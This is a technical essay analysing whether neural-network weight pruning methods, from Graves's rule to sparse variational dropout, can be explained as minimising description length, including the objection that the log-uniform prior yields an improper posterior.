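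The solution with the lowest total description length was the useless one that always predicts the mean. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. The result is less surprising given how few bits a better fit saves. Under their code for the outputs, halving the mean squared error saves half a bit per training case, or 52.5 bits for all 105. Reducing the training error to 0.286 of the variance would save about 95 bits, so the network would shorten the total description only if its 521 weights took less than 0.2 bits each on average.

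The comparison is worse once the mixture's own parameters are counted. The mixture is a normalised prior, but Hinton and van Camp ignored the bits needed to send it. It has 14 free parameters: five means, five variances and four independent shares. At (1/2) log2 521, or about 4.5 bits each, they would add about 63 bits, roughly two-thirds of the 95 bits saved. The good network was a local minimum of the description length, which training reached because the bits for the weights counted for little at the start. As in soft weight-sharing, the code drew weights towards zero without removing any.

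### Graves's pruning rule

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves removed this restriction by drawing random weights from q during training and averaging the resulting gradients. The method works for most kinds of network. Its loss is the variational code length, which Graves interpreted as the total number of nats needed to send the training labels using the network.

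Graves tried uniform, Laplace and Gaussian priors. For q he used either a single value for each weight or a Gaussian, with noise that was fixed or learned. The best combination was a Gaussian prior shared by all the weights and a Gaussian q with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ for each weight. After every update he reset the prior's mean and variance to the values that gave the shortest code. The prior is normalised. The total leaves out the bits needed to send its two parameters, but at about 8.5 bits each they are negligible beside the tens of thousands of bits for the weights. Graves warned that a prior with many fitted parameters could carry information about the data and so undo the guarantee of generalisation that comes with compression.

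He tested the method on TIMIT, a corpus of recorded speech with phonetic transcriptions. He trained a network with 139,536 weights on 3,696 utterances to transcribe speech into 39 phonemes. Its phoneme error rate on the test set was 23.8 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for ordinary training and 27.4 percent for weight decay. The weights and training transcriptions together took 28.6 percent of the bits that a uniform code would need for the transcriptions alone, with an average of 0.53 bits per weight. This is much stronger evidence than the peptide experiment, because here the network did shorten the description of its training data.

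The network was not yet sparse, since under a Gaussian prior the cheapest weight is a noisy one. To prune it, Graves compared the density of q at zero with its density at its peak, and removed the weight if the ratio was high enough. For a Gaussian this means removing every weight with

|μ| / σ < λ.

He suggested keeping λ below about 0.83. At that value, the density at zero is 0.71 of the peak, the same as the average for a random draw from q, so zero is no less plausible than a typical draw. He then retrained the remaining weights.

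The following table gives his results. The last two columns come from multiplying his average number of bits per remaining weight by the number of weights and applying the position code from the worked example.

| λ | Weights left | Error after pruning (%) | Error after retraining (%) | Bits for weights | Bits for positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139,536 | 23.8 | – | 74,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52,984 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 74,200 | 133,600 |
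| 0.5 | 31,120 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 68,800 | 106,800 |
| 1 | 22,806 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 72,800 | 89,600 |
| 2 | 16,029 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 56,900 | 71,800 |

Removing 78 percent of the weights and retraining the rest lowered the error by half a percentage point. Yet it hardly shortened the code for the weights, since the removed ones had taken up almost no bits. Graves noted that the description of a pruned and retrained network should in principle include the list of removed weights, but he left this out because it does not affect the optimisation. With the list included, the pruned network at λ = 0.5 takes about 175,600 bits, more than twice as many as the unpruned one. Pruning would shorten the total description only if it shortened the code for the transcriptions by over 100,000 bits. Graves offered a different explanation for the lower error, namely that the gradient estimates are less noisy once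 the pruned weights no longer contribute random draws.

If the sender prunes without retraining, the list adds nothing to the message length, because the receiver learns q for every weight and can apply the same rule. But then the message describes the dense, noisy network, which is pruned only afterward.

The rule also doesn't take the prior into account, so it doesn't always remove the weights that take the fewest bits to encode. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, and the rule removes it first. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 takes only 0.7 bits, but the rule keeps it at the suggested threshold. In practice the two criteria overlap, as Graves observed, because the fitted prior usually has a mean near zero.

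### The same rule with a mixture prior

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pruned far more weights with the same ratio. Their prior was a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one broad and one very narrow. They kept it fixed during training because fitting it gave worse results. The prior has few parameters and can adapt faster than the weights, so when fitted it soon matched their poor starting values and then kept the weights close to those values.

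A fixed prior also makes the description length easier to calculate. Blundell and colleagues chose the two widths and the share from three candidate values each, so the sender needs less than five bits to specify one of the 27 combinations.

They trained a network with 2.4 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits. Its test error was 1.24 percent, and removing the 75 percent of weights with the lowest ratio left it unchanged. Removing 95 percent raised the error to 1.29 percent, and removing 98 percent raised it to 1.39 percent.

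The network tolerated pruning because many of its weights were noisy, and the threshold turned those weights into zeros. The narrow Gaussian at zero does not explain this result, because the weights did not gather there. Draws from the trained q covered a wider range than the weights of an ordinarily trained network, and fewer of them were near zero. The position code would need about 687,000 bits to list the surviving 5 percent, about four times the 166,000 bits needed to encode the labels without any network.

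Other work confirms that the threshold is a rule of thumb. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) compared it with a rival rule on three datasets and found that the rival rule worked better. In *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021), the share of weights that could safely be removed using the ratio depended on the prior. With a Laplace prior, that share was up to 30 percent of the weights in the fully connected layers, while a rule that combined Fisher information with weight magnitude removed up to 60 percent.

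### A fixed component at zero

Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, returned to the fitted mixture, this time to make networks smaller. They retrained already trained networks under a mixture of 17 Gaussians, one of which had a fixed mean of zero and a fixed share of 0.999. Training fitted the weights, the other 16 Gaussians, and the width of the Gaussian at zero. Afterwards, they set each weight to the mean of the Gaussian that most probably produced it. Weights assigned to the Gaussian at zero became exactly zero, and the rest took one of a few shared values.

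They tested the method on two small MNIST classifiers, LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5-Caffe, and on a larger network for CIFAR-10. The compression factors compare the size of the stored file with the network's size at 32 bits per weight.

| Network | Test error before (%) | Test error after (%) | Nonzero weights (%) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 4.3 | 64 times |
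| LeNet-5-Caffe | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 162 times |
| ResNet (light) | 6.48 | 8.50 | 6.6 | 45 times |

An earlier pipeline with separate steps for pruning, rounding and coding had compressed the two MNIST networks 40 and 39 times. The learned-code method was too slow for a network with 138 million weights.

These factors are for files that include the positions of the nonzero weights. LeNet-300-100 has about 266,000 weights, and its file takes roughly 133,000 bits. Encoding the 60,000 MNIST labels without a network takes 199,000 bits, so the network compresses them only if encoding them with its predictions takes less than 66,000 bits, or 1.1 per label. A classifier that gets 98 percent of new digits right should need much less than that, so this sparse network probably compresses its data.

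The mixture is again normalised. Its training objective leaves out the bits needed to encode the fitted parameters, but the decoder needs only the means, which take at most 17 × 32 = 544 bits. The code also plays a larger part in producing the zeros than it did in Graves's method. The penalty gathered the weights tightly around zero during retraining, and the mixture determined which of them were rounded to zero, without a separate threshold on noise.

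Two choices nevertheless separate the procedure from minimising a description length. Ullrich and colleagues multiplied the code length of the weights by 0.005, so one bit saved on the labels counted as much as 200 bits saved on the weights. They also set the prior's share of zeros to 0.999 by hand, and described this as a way to enforce a desired pruning rate. That share does not match the result for LeNet-300-100, where the actual proportion of zeros is 0.957. Identifying the zero weights takes about 114,000 bits with a share of 0.999 and 68,000 with a share of 0.957. The prior gave zeros a short enough code to produce a sparse network, but Ullrich and colleagues chose how strongly it favoured them.

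### What follows without an improper prior

The objection that the posterior cannot be normalised does not apply to these results. In classification, the probability P(D|w) of the labels is at most one for every w. If the prior has total mass one, the evidence Z, which averages P(D|w) over the prior, is also at most one. Z is greater than zero for any network that gives every label some probability, so the posterior is proper. The same holds for a fitted prior once its parameters are fixed and the receiver knows them.

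Proper priors are therefore enough to produce a training penalty that drives most weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. The connection between the code and the zeros is strongest when the prior has a component at zero and the sender rounds weights to it. When weights are pruned by a threshold on μ/σ, the code explains why many can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but the number removed depends on the threshold.

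A learned weight code can also include the bits needed to describe the code itself. Shaw and colleagues define one that first sends the parameters of a fitted mixture, using lengths that satisfy Kraft's inequality, and then sends the noisy weights. They tested its variational objective on transformers that had to tell whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones. A network with weights set by hand took about 870 bits and was right on all the test strings, which were longer than those in training. Networks trained with the same objective from random weights also fitted the training data, but they took 2.8 million bits and were right on only 60.4 percent of the longer strings. In a simpler task, the fitted mixture collapsed into a single broad peak, which removed the reward for clustering. A proper code can thus strongly favour a simple network that ordinary training does not find.

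## The case from the log-uniform prior and variational dropout

Most of the learned weight codes used a prior fitted to the weights. Variational dropout instead uses a fixed prior with no parameters to fit or send. This prior derives from dropout, a training method that was already widely used.

### From dropout to noisy weights

Dropout adds noise during training to prevent overfitting. The original version sets each input of a layer to zero with probability p at every training step. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each input by a random number with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1−p). If p is 0.5, α is 1.

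Multiplying an input by a random number ξ and then by a weight θ is the same as multiplying it by the noisy weight θξ. If ξ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance α, the noisy weight is Gaussian with mean θ and variance αθ², written N(θ, αθ²). Its noise ratio, the variance divided by the squared mean, is α whatever the size of θ. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) interpreted this distribution as a variational posterior q, which makes dropout a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

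Noise on an input affects every weight that the input passes through. Kingma and colleagues treat this case separately from the one in which each weight has its own noise, and later work on sparsity uses the second case. They made training with independent noise practical by drawing a layer's weighted sums directly instead of drawing new weights for each example, which is possible because the sums are also Gaussian. In their test, this cut one pass through the training data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4 seconds.

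### Why only one prior fits

With α fixed, dropout training adjusts θ only to raise the average log-probability of the correct labels. The evidence lower bound also subtracts the KL divergence from the prior, so dropout maximises the bound only if this divergence is the same for every θ.

The divergence is the average of log2 q(w) minus the average of log2 p(w). If we write a noisy weight as w = θε, with ε drawn from N(1, α), then doubling θ makes q twice as wide and half as high. In general the first average contains the term −log2|θ|. Under a prior with density proportional to 1/|w|, the second average contains the same term, because log2 p(w) = −log2|θ| − log2|ε| + constant. The two cancel, leaving

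KL(q‖p) = E[log2 q_α(ε)] + E[log2|ε|] + constant,

where q_α is the density of ε. The right side depends on α alone.

Kingma and colleagues point out that the log-uniform prior is the only one that makes the code length independent of θ, since any further term in log p(w) would have an average under q that depends on θ. When the noise is small, q covers a short interval around θ whose width is proportional to |θ|, and the code length depends on the prior's mass in that interval. That mass is the same for every θ only if the density falls as 1/|θ|.

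The log-uniform prior is flat on the logarithm of the weight's size, so it gives the range from 0.01 to 0.02 the same mass as the range from 1 to 2. There are infinitely many such doublings, so the prior's total mass is infinite. This led to the later objection that the posterior cannot be normalised.

Hron and colleagues explain that variational dropout was meant to restrain the weights only through noise, without shrinking them. Under a Gaussian prior, the number of bits also depends on a weight's size. With 10 percent noise, a weight of 2 takes 4.5 bits under a standard Gaussian, and a weight of 0.02 takes 8.2. Under the log-uniform prior, both take the same number of bits.

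### The floating-point argument

Kingma and colleagues also justified the prior in terms of description length. They regarded the floating-point format, in which computers store most network weights, as the optimal code for numbers drawn from the log-uniform prior.

The format is a binary version of scientific notation. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, describe the 16-bit variant in which developers store most large language models. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for the digits after the point, called the mantissa. The value is

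± 2^(e − 127) × 1.mantissa.

Each exponent covers one doubling, such as the range from 1 to 2, and every doubling contains 128 evenly spaced values. A random string of bits is therefore equally likely to land in any doubling, which matches the log-uniform prior almost exactly. Within a doubling, the prior gives slightly more weight to smaller values while the format weights all values equally, but this mismatch wastes only about 0.03 bits per number.

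Kingma and colleagues make the argument in an appendix, where they are more careful than in their main text. They call the format "close to optimal" and give the prior a finite range, which makes it proper. They put that range at roughly 2^(−8) to 2^8 for single precision, the usual 32-bit format. This seems to be a slip, because single precision has eight exponent bits and covers about 254 doublings, from 2^(−126) to 2^128.

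On this reading, the KL term limits the number of significant digits the network stores. If the noise on a weight falls from 10 percent of its mean to 1 percent, the KL divergence rises by log2 10, or 3.3 bits, which is the information in one more decimal digit. The increase is the same for a weight of 0.002 as for a weight of 200. Dropout with a fixed α gives every weight the same number of digits, while learning α allows more digits when they improve the fit to the data enough to offset the increase in the KL term.

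This is a coherent argument for storing weights imprecisely, but it is not by itself a reason to set them to zero. In a 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point format, zero takes as many bits as any other number.

The claim also holds only if the weights follow the prior, and trained weights do not. If they were log-uniform over the whole range of the format, the exponent would carry almost 8 bits of information. Zhang and colleagues measured about 2.6 bits in recent language models, where only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. Recoding the exponents made the models about 30 percent smaller without changing any weights.

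More recent measurements give similar results. *LCT* (2026) found 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the exponents of trained weights, close to the 2.545 bits of a standard Gaussian. *NeuralZip* (2026) found 2.69 to 3.35 bits in the exponents and about 6.97 of a possible 7 bits in the mantissa. The log-uniform prior and a Gaussian both give this mantissa figure, so it doesn't favor either one. So for ordinary dense networks, the floating-point format wastes around five bits per weight, and a Gaussian of the right width describes the weights much better than the log-uniform prior.

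### A separate noise ratio for every weight

Kingma and colleagues learned α from the data, but never let it exceed 1. Larger values made the gradients so noisy that training got stuck. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with learned noise did as well as or better than networks with fixed dropout. The advantage was clearest in small networks, where the learned noise was much lower. The most accurate version divided the KL term by three, so its objective was no longer a description length. They did not report any sparsity.

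Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit and gave every weight its own α. They first had to reduce the noise in the gradients. The noisy weight was originally written as θ(1 + √α ε), with ε now drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its derivative with respect to θ is 1 + √α ε. If α is 100, this derivative has a standard deviation of 10 and is negative 46 percent of the time, so a training step often moves θ in the wrong direction.

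Their remedy was to write the same weight as θ + σε and train θ and σ separately, which makes the weight's derivative with respect to θ exactly 1. The distribution of the weight and the objective stay the same, and α can still be calculated as σ²/θ². With this additive form, training converged much faster and reached a better objective value and a sparser network.

They also needed the KL divergence for large α, where the approximation from 2015 fails. They estimated it from ten million random draws and fitted the formula

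−KL ≈ k1 S(k2 + k3 ln α) − ½ ln(1 + 1/α) + C,

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), k1 = 0.63576, k2 = 1.87320 and k3 = 1.48695. The result is in nats and is accurate to within 0.009. C is a constant that the prior leaves undetermined.

The divergence falls steadily as α rises, so more noise relative to the mean always lowers the penalty. Only the need to predict the labels limits α. Noise on a weight that matters to the predictions makes the correct labels less probable, so training settles on a moderate α for that weight. The α of a weight that does not matter can grow without limit.

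Training keeps a weight with a very large α from becoming wildly random by shrinking its mean. Molchanov and colleagues show this for linear regression. With a single input, the best mean for a given α is the least-squares value divided by 1 + α. At α = 10,000, the mean is about a ten-thousandth of the least-squares value, and the standard deviation of the noise is about a hundredth of it. As α goes to infinity, both go to zero, which removes the weight.

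The log-uniform prior has an advantage over the Gaussian prior here, because under the Gaussian a weight fixed at exactly zero has infinite KL divergence. Under the log-uniform prior, a weight with mean zero has the same KL divergence however large or small its noise is. The noise can therefore shrink without increasing the KL divergence, and replacing the weight with zero afterwards barely changes the network.

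In practice, no weight reaches exactly zero while training adds noise, so Molchanov and colleagues remove every weight with ln α above 3, which corresponds to an α of about 20 or a binary dropout rate of just over 0.95. This is Graves's rule with a stricter threshold, since it removes a weight when |μ|/σ is below 0.22, while Graves had suggested limits up to about 0.83. Removing the weights usually did not reduce accuracy, and the networks needed no retraining.

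### How much a weight must contribute to survive

We can also use the formula to estimate which weights survive. Suppose the other weights are fixed and the loss rises with the square of a weight's distance from its best value. Let T be the number of nats the best value saves in coding the labels, compared with zero. With noise ratio α and the best mean for that α, coding the labels takes Tα/(1 + α) more nats than at the best value. If we add the KL divergence and minimise the sum over α, the resulting α is above 20 when T is below about 0.55 nats, or 0.8 bits.

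Variational dropout thus removes a weight that saves less than 0.8 bits on the whole training set. Under the position code in the worked example, a weight had to save 13.6 bits to be included. The threshold for keeping an isolated weight is therefore much lower under variational dropout than under a code that must record the position of each weight it keeps. Variational dropout can still remove nearly all the weights of a large network if most of them contribute almost nothing once the others have adapted.

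### The undetermined constant

An improper prior has no normalising constant, so the KL divergence is defined only up to an additive constant C. Kingma and colleagues chose C to make the divergence zero at α = 1. Molchanov and colleagues set C = −k1 instead, so that the divergence approaches zero as α goes to infinity and a removed weight adds nothing to it. They note that the objective can then be compared between networks of different sizes.

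The next table shows the penalty under their convention. For comparison, its last column gives the KL divergence from a proper log-uniform prior covering the 254 doublings of single precision.

| Noise ratio α | Noise as a share of the mean | Penalty with removal set to zero (bits) | KL from the finite-range prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.6 | 6.1 |
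| 20 | 450% | 0.04 | 5.5 |
| Infinite | – | 0 | 5.5 |

The two columns differ by 5.5 bits in every row. This constant difference has no gradient, so it doesn't affect training. It also doesn't affect comparisons between networks with the same number of weights, but a comparison with a smaller network, or with no network at all, depends entirely on it. At 5.5 bits each, the 266,000 weights of LeNet-300-100 would take almost 1.5 million bits even if the method had removed all of them, while encoding the MNIST labels without a network takes only 199,000 bits.

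The floating-point code has no short codeword for a removed weight, so the zero in the table is a convention rather than a codeword length.

### Results on small networks

Molchanov and colleagues tested the method on the same two MNIST networks that Ullrich and colleagues used. The table shows how many weights the original network had for each one that remained. Dynamic network surgery is a pruning method that can restore weights it has removed.

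| Method | LeNet-300-100: test error (%) | LeNet-300-100: reduction in weights | LeNet-5-Caffe: test error (%) | LeNet-5-Caffe: reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.64 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Pruning and retraining | 1.59 | 12 times | 0.77 | 12 times |
| Dynamic network surgery | 1.99 | 56 times | 0.91 | 111 times |
| Soft weight-sharing | 1.94 | 23 times | 0.97 | 200 times |
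| Sparse variational dropout | 1.92 | 68 times | 0.75 | 280 times |

The method produced the sparsest version of each network. Its error was slightly lower than the original network's on LeNet-5-Caffe and 0.28 percentage points higher on LeNet-300-100. Nobody had to choose each layer's sparsity. In LeNet-300-100, training removed 98.9 percent of the weights in the first layer but only 62 percent in the last.

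They also trained a larger image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, modelled on the VGG design. On CIFAR-10 its error was 7.3 percent both before and after the method reduced the number of weights 48-fold. For wider versions of the network, the reduction was more than 65-fold with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the reduction reached 41-fold with a moderate loss of accuracy.

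Molchanov and colleagues stress that they measured sparsity, not compressed size. We can estimate the compressed size for LeNet-300-100, where about 3,900 weights remained. The position code from the worked example needs about 29,400 bits for their positions and, if 8 bits are enough for each value, another 31,300 for the values. The total is less than a third of the bits needed for the MNIST labels. The sparse network therefore probably has a short description under this code, although its training did not use the code.

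### Early pruning

Larger networks trained from random weights ended up sparser but much less accurate. The penalty acts from the first step, before the weights have learned anything useful, so training removed many weights that the network would have needed. Hinton and van Camp had a similar problem in 1993, when training on their full objective made the network predict the mean.

Molchanov and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to train the network normally, then switch to variational dropout for 10 to 30 passes through the data. The other, called warm-up, multiplies the KL term by a factor that rises from zero to one during training. Both leave the final objective unchanged and alter only where the search starts or how it proceeds. The starting point mattered little for the two MNIST networks but a lot for the VGG-like network, which they pre-trained.

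This dependence weakens the explanation of sparsity by description length. If the objective alone determined the outcome, training from a different starting point would lead to the same network. Molchanov and colleagues chose between starting points by the final value of the objective, which is reasonable under MDL but only ranks the solutions that training found.

### Random labels

One experiment replaced the correct labels with random ones. Large networks can memorise such labels, and those tested did so even with binary dropout at a rate of 0.5. Variational dropout removed every weight from a fully connected network trained on MNIST and from VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, so each network gave the same prediction for every image.

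Molchanov and colleagues could still make a network keep the random labels by first training it to memorise them and then switching to variational dropout, but the objective was worse for this network than for one with no weights left. This comparison does not depend on C, because both networks have the same number of weights before removal.

A true description length would also favour removing every weight when the labels are random. By Kraft's inequality, at most one in 2^k of all possible labellings can have a codeword k bits shorter than the plain list of labels, so memorising random labels almost never shortens the message. But the experiment does not show that the penalty is a code length, because any penalty larger than the improvement in fit from memorisation would also remove every weight. Molchanov and colleagues concluded only that the method may penalise memorisation and favour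 generalisation, and called for a more thorough investigation.

### Larger networks and simpler pruning

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the method on a much larger scale. They ran more than 4,000 experiments with ResNet-50, an image classifier, and a transformer that translated English into German. They mainly compared the method with magnitude pruning, which gradually removes the smallest weights during training and uses no noise, priors or codes.

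On the transformer, magnitude pruning did better than variational dropout once at least 80 percent of the weights were gone. On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning, and kept accuracy above 70 percent with fewer than 4 percent of the weights, compared with 76.7 percent for the dense network. Gale and colleagues attribute this to how variational dropout distributes the remaining weights, since it spared the first and last layers while their magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. When they left the first layer dense, pruned the last one less and trained for longer, magnitude pruning did better at all but the highest levels of sparsity.

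Variational dropout also more than doubled the memory needed for ResNet-50, and the transformer took 1.65 times as long to train with it as with magnitude pruning. Because magnitude pruning does about as well without any coding argument behind it, the accuracy of the sparse networks is weak evidence that description length identifies the right weights to remove.

Even so, the method remains part of the standard account of pruning. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 thesis, lists it among Bayesian approaches, along with an extension that removes whole groups of weights and uses the MDL principle to allocate bits to the remaining weights.

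### A better score without sparsity

If minimising the objective explains the sparsity, the networks with the best scores should be sparse. In *Variance Networks*, Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2018), a team that included all three inventors of sparse variational dropout, found that the best-scoring networks were not sparse. They used the same objective but restricted the form of the noisy weights in several ways. The most severe restriction fixed every mean at zero and let training adjust only the variances.

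Such a layer can still carry information. Its outputs are random with mean zero, but their variance depends on the input, and later layers can learn to tell large outputs from small ones. Averaging the predictions over many draws of the weights then gives a reliable answer. The table shows the results on MNIST. A higher evidence lower bound is better, and the third column gives the accuracy of a single network with each weight set to its mean.

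| Form of the noisy weights | Evidence lower bound | Accuracy using the means (%) | Accuracy averaged over draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All means fixed at zero | −4.0 | 11.3 | 99.4 |
| One α for each layer | −17.4 | 11.3 | 99.2 |
| One α for each weight | −602.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Separate mean and variance (additive form) | −227.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

The last two rows use the same family of distributions and differ only in how training adjusts them. That family includes weights with means arbitrarily close to zero, so it could match the score in the first row. Training did not reach those solutions and stopped at ones that score much worse but happen to be useful.

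The first row also undermines the removal rule. When a weight has a mean of zero, α is infinite, so the rule would delete every such weight. Deleting them leaves a network with an accuracy of 11.3 percent, which is no better than guessing. The objective assigns the same penalty to every zero-mean Gaussian, whatever its variance, and the chosen constant makes that penalty zero. Under the finite-range prior, each of these weights would take 5.5 bits to tell the receiver the scale of its noise.

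Looking back on the method in *Prior Knowledge for Deep Learning*, Ashukha (2022) accepts that the "sparse solution is just a local optimum". He adds that training starts with small variances and does not change them much. If so, most weights reach a high noise ratio because their means shrink towards zero while their noise stays about the same.

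## The objection that the posterior cannot be normalised

If the quantity being minimised were not a code length, even a search that always found the best solution would not explain the sparsity. Hron and colleagues raised this problem in 2017. Their argument concerns the evidence Z, which must be finite for a posterior to exist. An improper prior can still give a proper posterior, as a flat prior on a Gaussian mean does after one observation, but the log-uniform prior makes Z infinite for practically every neural network, whatever the data.

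### Infinite mass near zero

Hron and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that the posterior is improper if the likelihood is continuous and greater than zero at w = 0 for some weight w. We can first prove this for one weight, with the others fixed.

1. Let ε be the likelihood at w = 0, and choose a number r between 0 and ε.
2. By continuity, there is a distance δ such that the likelihood exceeds r whenever |w| < δ.
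3. Z is the integral of the likelihood times the prior density C/|w|. Neither factor is ever negative, so Z is at least as large as the part of the integral between −δ and δ:

Z ≥ r ∫ C/|w| dw from −δ to δ = 2rC ∫ dw/w from 0 to δ = ∞.

The last integral is infinite because the interval from δ/2 to δ adds ln 2, the interval from δ/4 to δ/2 adds another ln 2, and so on without end. This is true for any positive C. In an ordinary classifier, the same holds at every setting of the other weights, so integrating over them cannot make Z finite.

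Standard networks meet the condition. Setting a weight to zero removes one connection, but the rest of the network still gives every label some probability. A small change in the weight changes those probabilities only slightly. Hron and colleagues mention networks with sigmoid or rectified linear units and the usual likelihoods for classification and regression.

More data does not help. With 60,000 labels, the likelihood at w = 0 may be extremely small, but it is still positive, and any positive number times an infinite mass is infinite.

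### Infinite mass in the tail

The prior also has infinite mass on very large weights, and the data sometimes leave that mass infinite. Hron and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on a single input x, where the probability of the label y = 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−xw)). Suppose the only observation is x = 1 with y = 1. This observation favours a positive w but does not limit its size, since the likelihood is at least 0.73 for every w above 1. Each of the intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on therefore adds at least 0.73 × C ln 2 to Z, which makes Z infinite.

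A second observation with x = 1 and y = 0 would make the tail integrable, because the likelihood would then fall exponentially in both directions. But the likelihood at w = 0 would be 1/4, so Proposition 1 would still apply. Data can therefore make the posterior integrable in the tails but never around zero, the region that matters for pruning.

Without a finite Z, even simple summaries of the posterior, such as its mean, are undefined. There is also no most probable weight, because the density grows without limit as w approaches zero.

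### From no posterior to no code

Hron and colleagues infer in one sentence that without a proper posterior there is no MDL explanation. This inference needs more detail, because a code for weights requires a proper prior but does not in itself require a posterior. Two arguments connect the variational code length to real messages, and both fail here.

In one argument, it is an approximation to −log2 Z, the length of the labels under a code that averages over all possible weights. Such a code exists only if the values of Z for all possible labellings sum to at most one. For any fixed w, the probabilities of all labellings sum to one, so the values of Z sum to the total mass of the prior, which is infinite. In the logistic example, Z is infinite for both labels, so it cannot be used to predict which label is more likely. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*,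 allow distributions that sum to less than one, but write that measures that sum to more "have no place in MDL".

The other argument is bits-back coding, in which the sender transmits a noisy weight with a code built from the prior. On a grid of width d, the m-th grid point on either side of zero would get −log2(C/m) bits. These lengths contribute 2C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) to the sum in Kraft's inequality, which makes the sum infinite. Rissanen's code for the integers has to avoid this series. At zero, the formula gives a length of minus infinity.

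The improper prior alone blocks the bits-back argument. The usual remedy is to use some of the data to turn an improper prior into a proper distribution, but this fails because the posterior is improper too. The objection is to the claim that variational dropout removes weights because it minimises a description length. The pruned networks may still have short descriptions under some other code, such as the position code.

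### The reply from finite precision

Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, agreed that the improper prior makes the model flawed. The problem took another form in their model, which multiplied each unit's output by a positive noise variable with a log-uniform prior in order to remove whole units instead of single weights. Their q was log-normal, so the logarithm of the noise variable was Gaussian. Such a q can widen as far as training allows, coming ever closer to the prior. The KL divergence is infinite for every finite setting of q's parameters, and the only optimum is a q that has spread without limit and contains no information from the data.

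Their solution relies on the limited range of numbers that computers can store. Single precision holds positive numbers from about 1.2 × 10^(−38) to 3.4 × 10^38, and almost all of the log-uniform prior lies outside this range. They therefore truncate both the prior and q to the same finite interval on the logarithmic scale. *BMRS* (2024), a later method for removing whole units, builds on the same pair of distributions and also interprets the prior as a limit on floating-point precision.

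A truncated prior is proper, so it has a proper posterior and a valid code, but Hron and colleagues object to the choice of limits. They show that the results do not converge as the range widens, so truncation is not a harmless technicality.

Take the logistic example again, with a prior proportional to 1/|w| when |w| lies between e^a and e^b, and zero elsewhere. The likelihoods of w and −w sum to one, which makes the integrals easy. The posterior mean after the single observation is

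[h(e^b) + h(−e^b) − h(e^a) − h(−e^a)] / (b − a), where h(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

For a wide range this is close to (e^b − 1.4)/(b − a), so the largest allowed weight affects the numerator, while the smallest affects only the width b − a. The table gives the result for several ranges.

| Smallest size of w | Largest size of w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−5) | e^5, or 148 | 14.7 |
| e^(−10) | e^10, or 22,026 | 1,101 |
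| 1.2 × 10^(−38) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.9 × 10^36 |
| e^(−22,016) | e^10, or 22,026 | 1.0 |
| e^(−1,000) | 6.9 | 0.006 |

If both limits move outwards at the same rate, the mean goes to infinity. Hron and colleagues point out that moving the limits this way corresponds to using a number format with a larger range. Double precision, which reaches about 10^308, would raise the mean to about 10^305. If the lower limit moves faster, the mean can converge to zero or to any chosen positive number.

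The posterior mean is a harsh test, because a few enormous weights dominate it without affecting predictions much. The probability that a second observation with x = 1 has the same label as the first is more stable, but it also depends on the limits. For a wide symmetric range it is about 3/4, because half the prior mass lies on weights so small that the first label doesn't help predict the second, and the other half on weights so large that the labels are certain to match. The probability approaches 1/2 if the lower limit moves much faster than the upper one, and 1 if the upper limit moves much faster. Encoding a matching second label therefore takes about 0.4 bits, 1 bit or almost none, depending on a choice of limits that the number format was supposed to make harmless.

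A defender can accept one particular range as part of the prior without inconsistency, but the range is then an assumption about the weights that needs its own justification. Grünwald and Roos have the same reservation about restricting parameters to a bounded set, because it is unclear where to put the boundaries.

### What truncation adds to the code length

Once the prior is proper, the constant that variational dropout leaves out has a definite value, which we can calculate. The exact formula that Hron and colleagues derived for the KL divergence gives, for a Gaussian q with mean zero,

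KL(q‖p) = −log2 C − 2.96 bits,

whatever the standard deviation, as long as it lies well inside the range. Under the truncated prior, C is 1/(2(b − a)), where the 2 accounts for positive and negative weights. For single precision, b − a is 176.1, so −log2 C is 8.5 bits. This leaves 5.5 bits for a fully noisy weight, the kind that the method removes.

The calculation needs one adjustment, because a Gaussian centred on zero gives a probability of about 10^(−38) to values closer to zero than the prior allows, which is enough to make the KL divergence infinite. Truncating q to the prior's range, as Neklyudov and colleagues do, removes the problem and changes the result negligibly. The truncated prior still gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, the value that pruning assigns.

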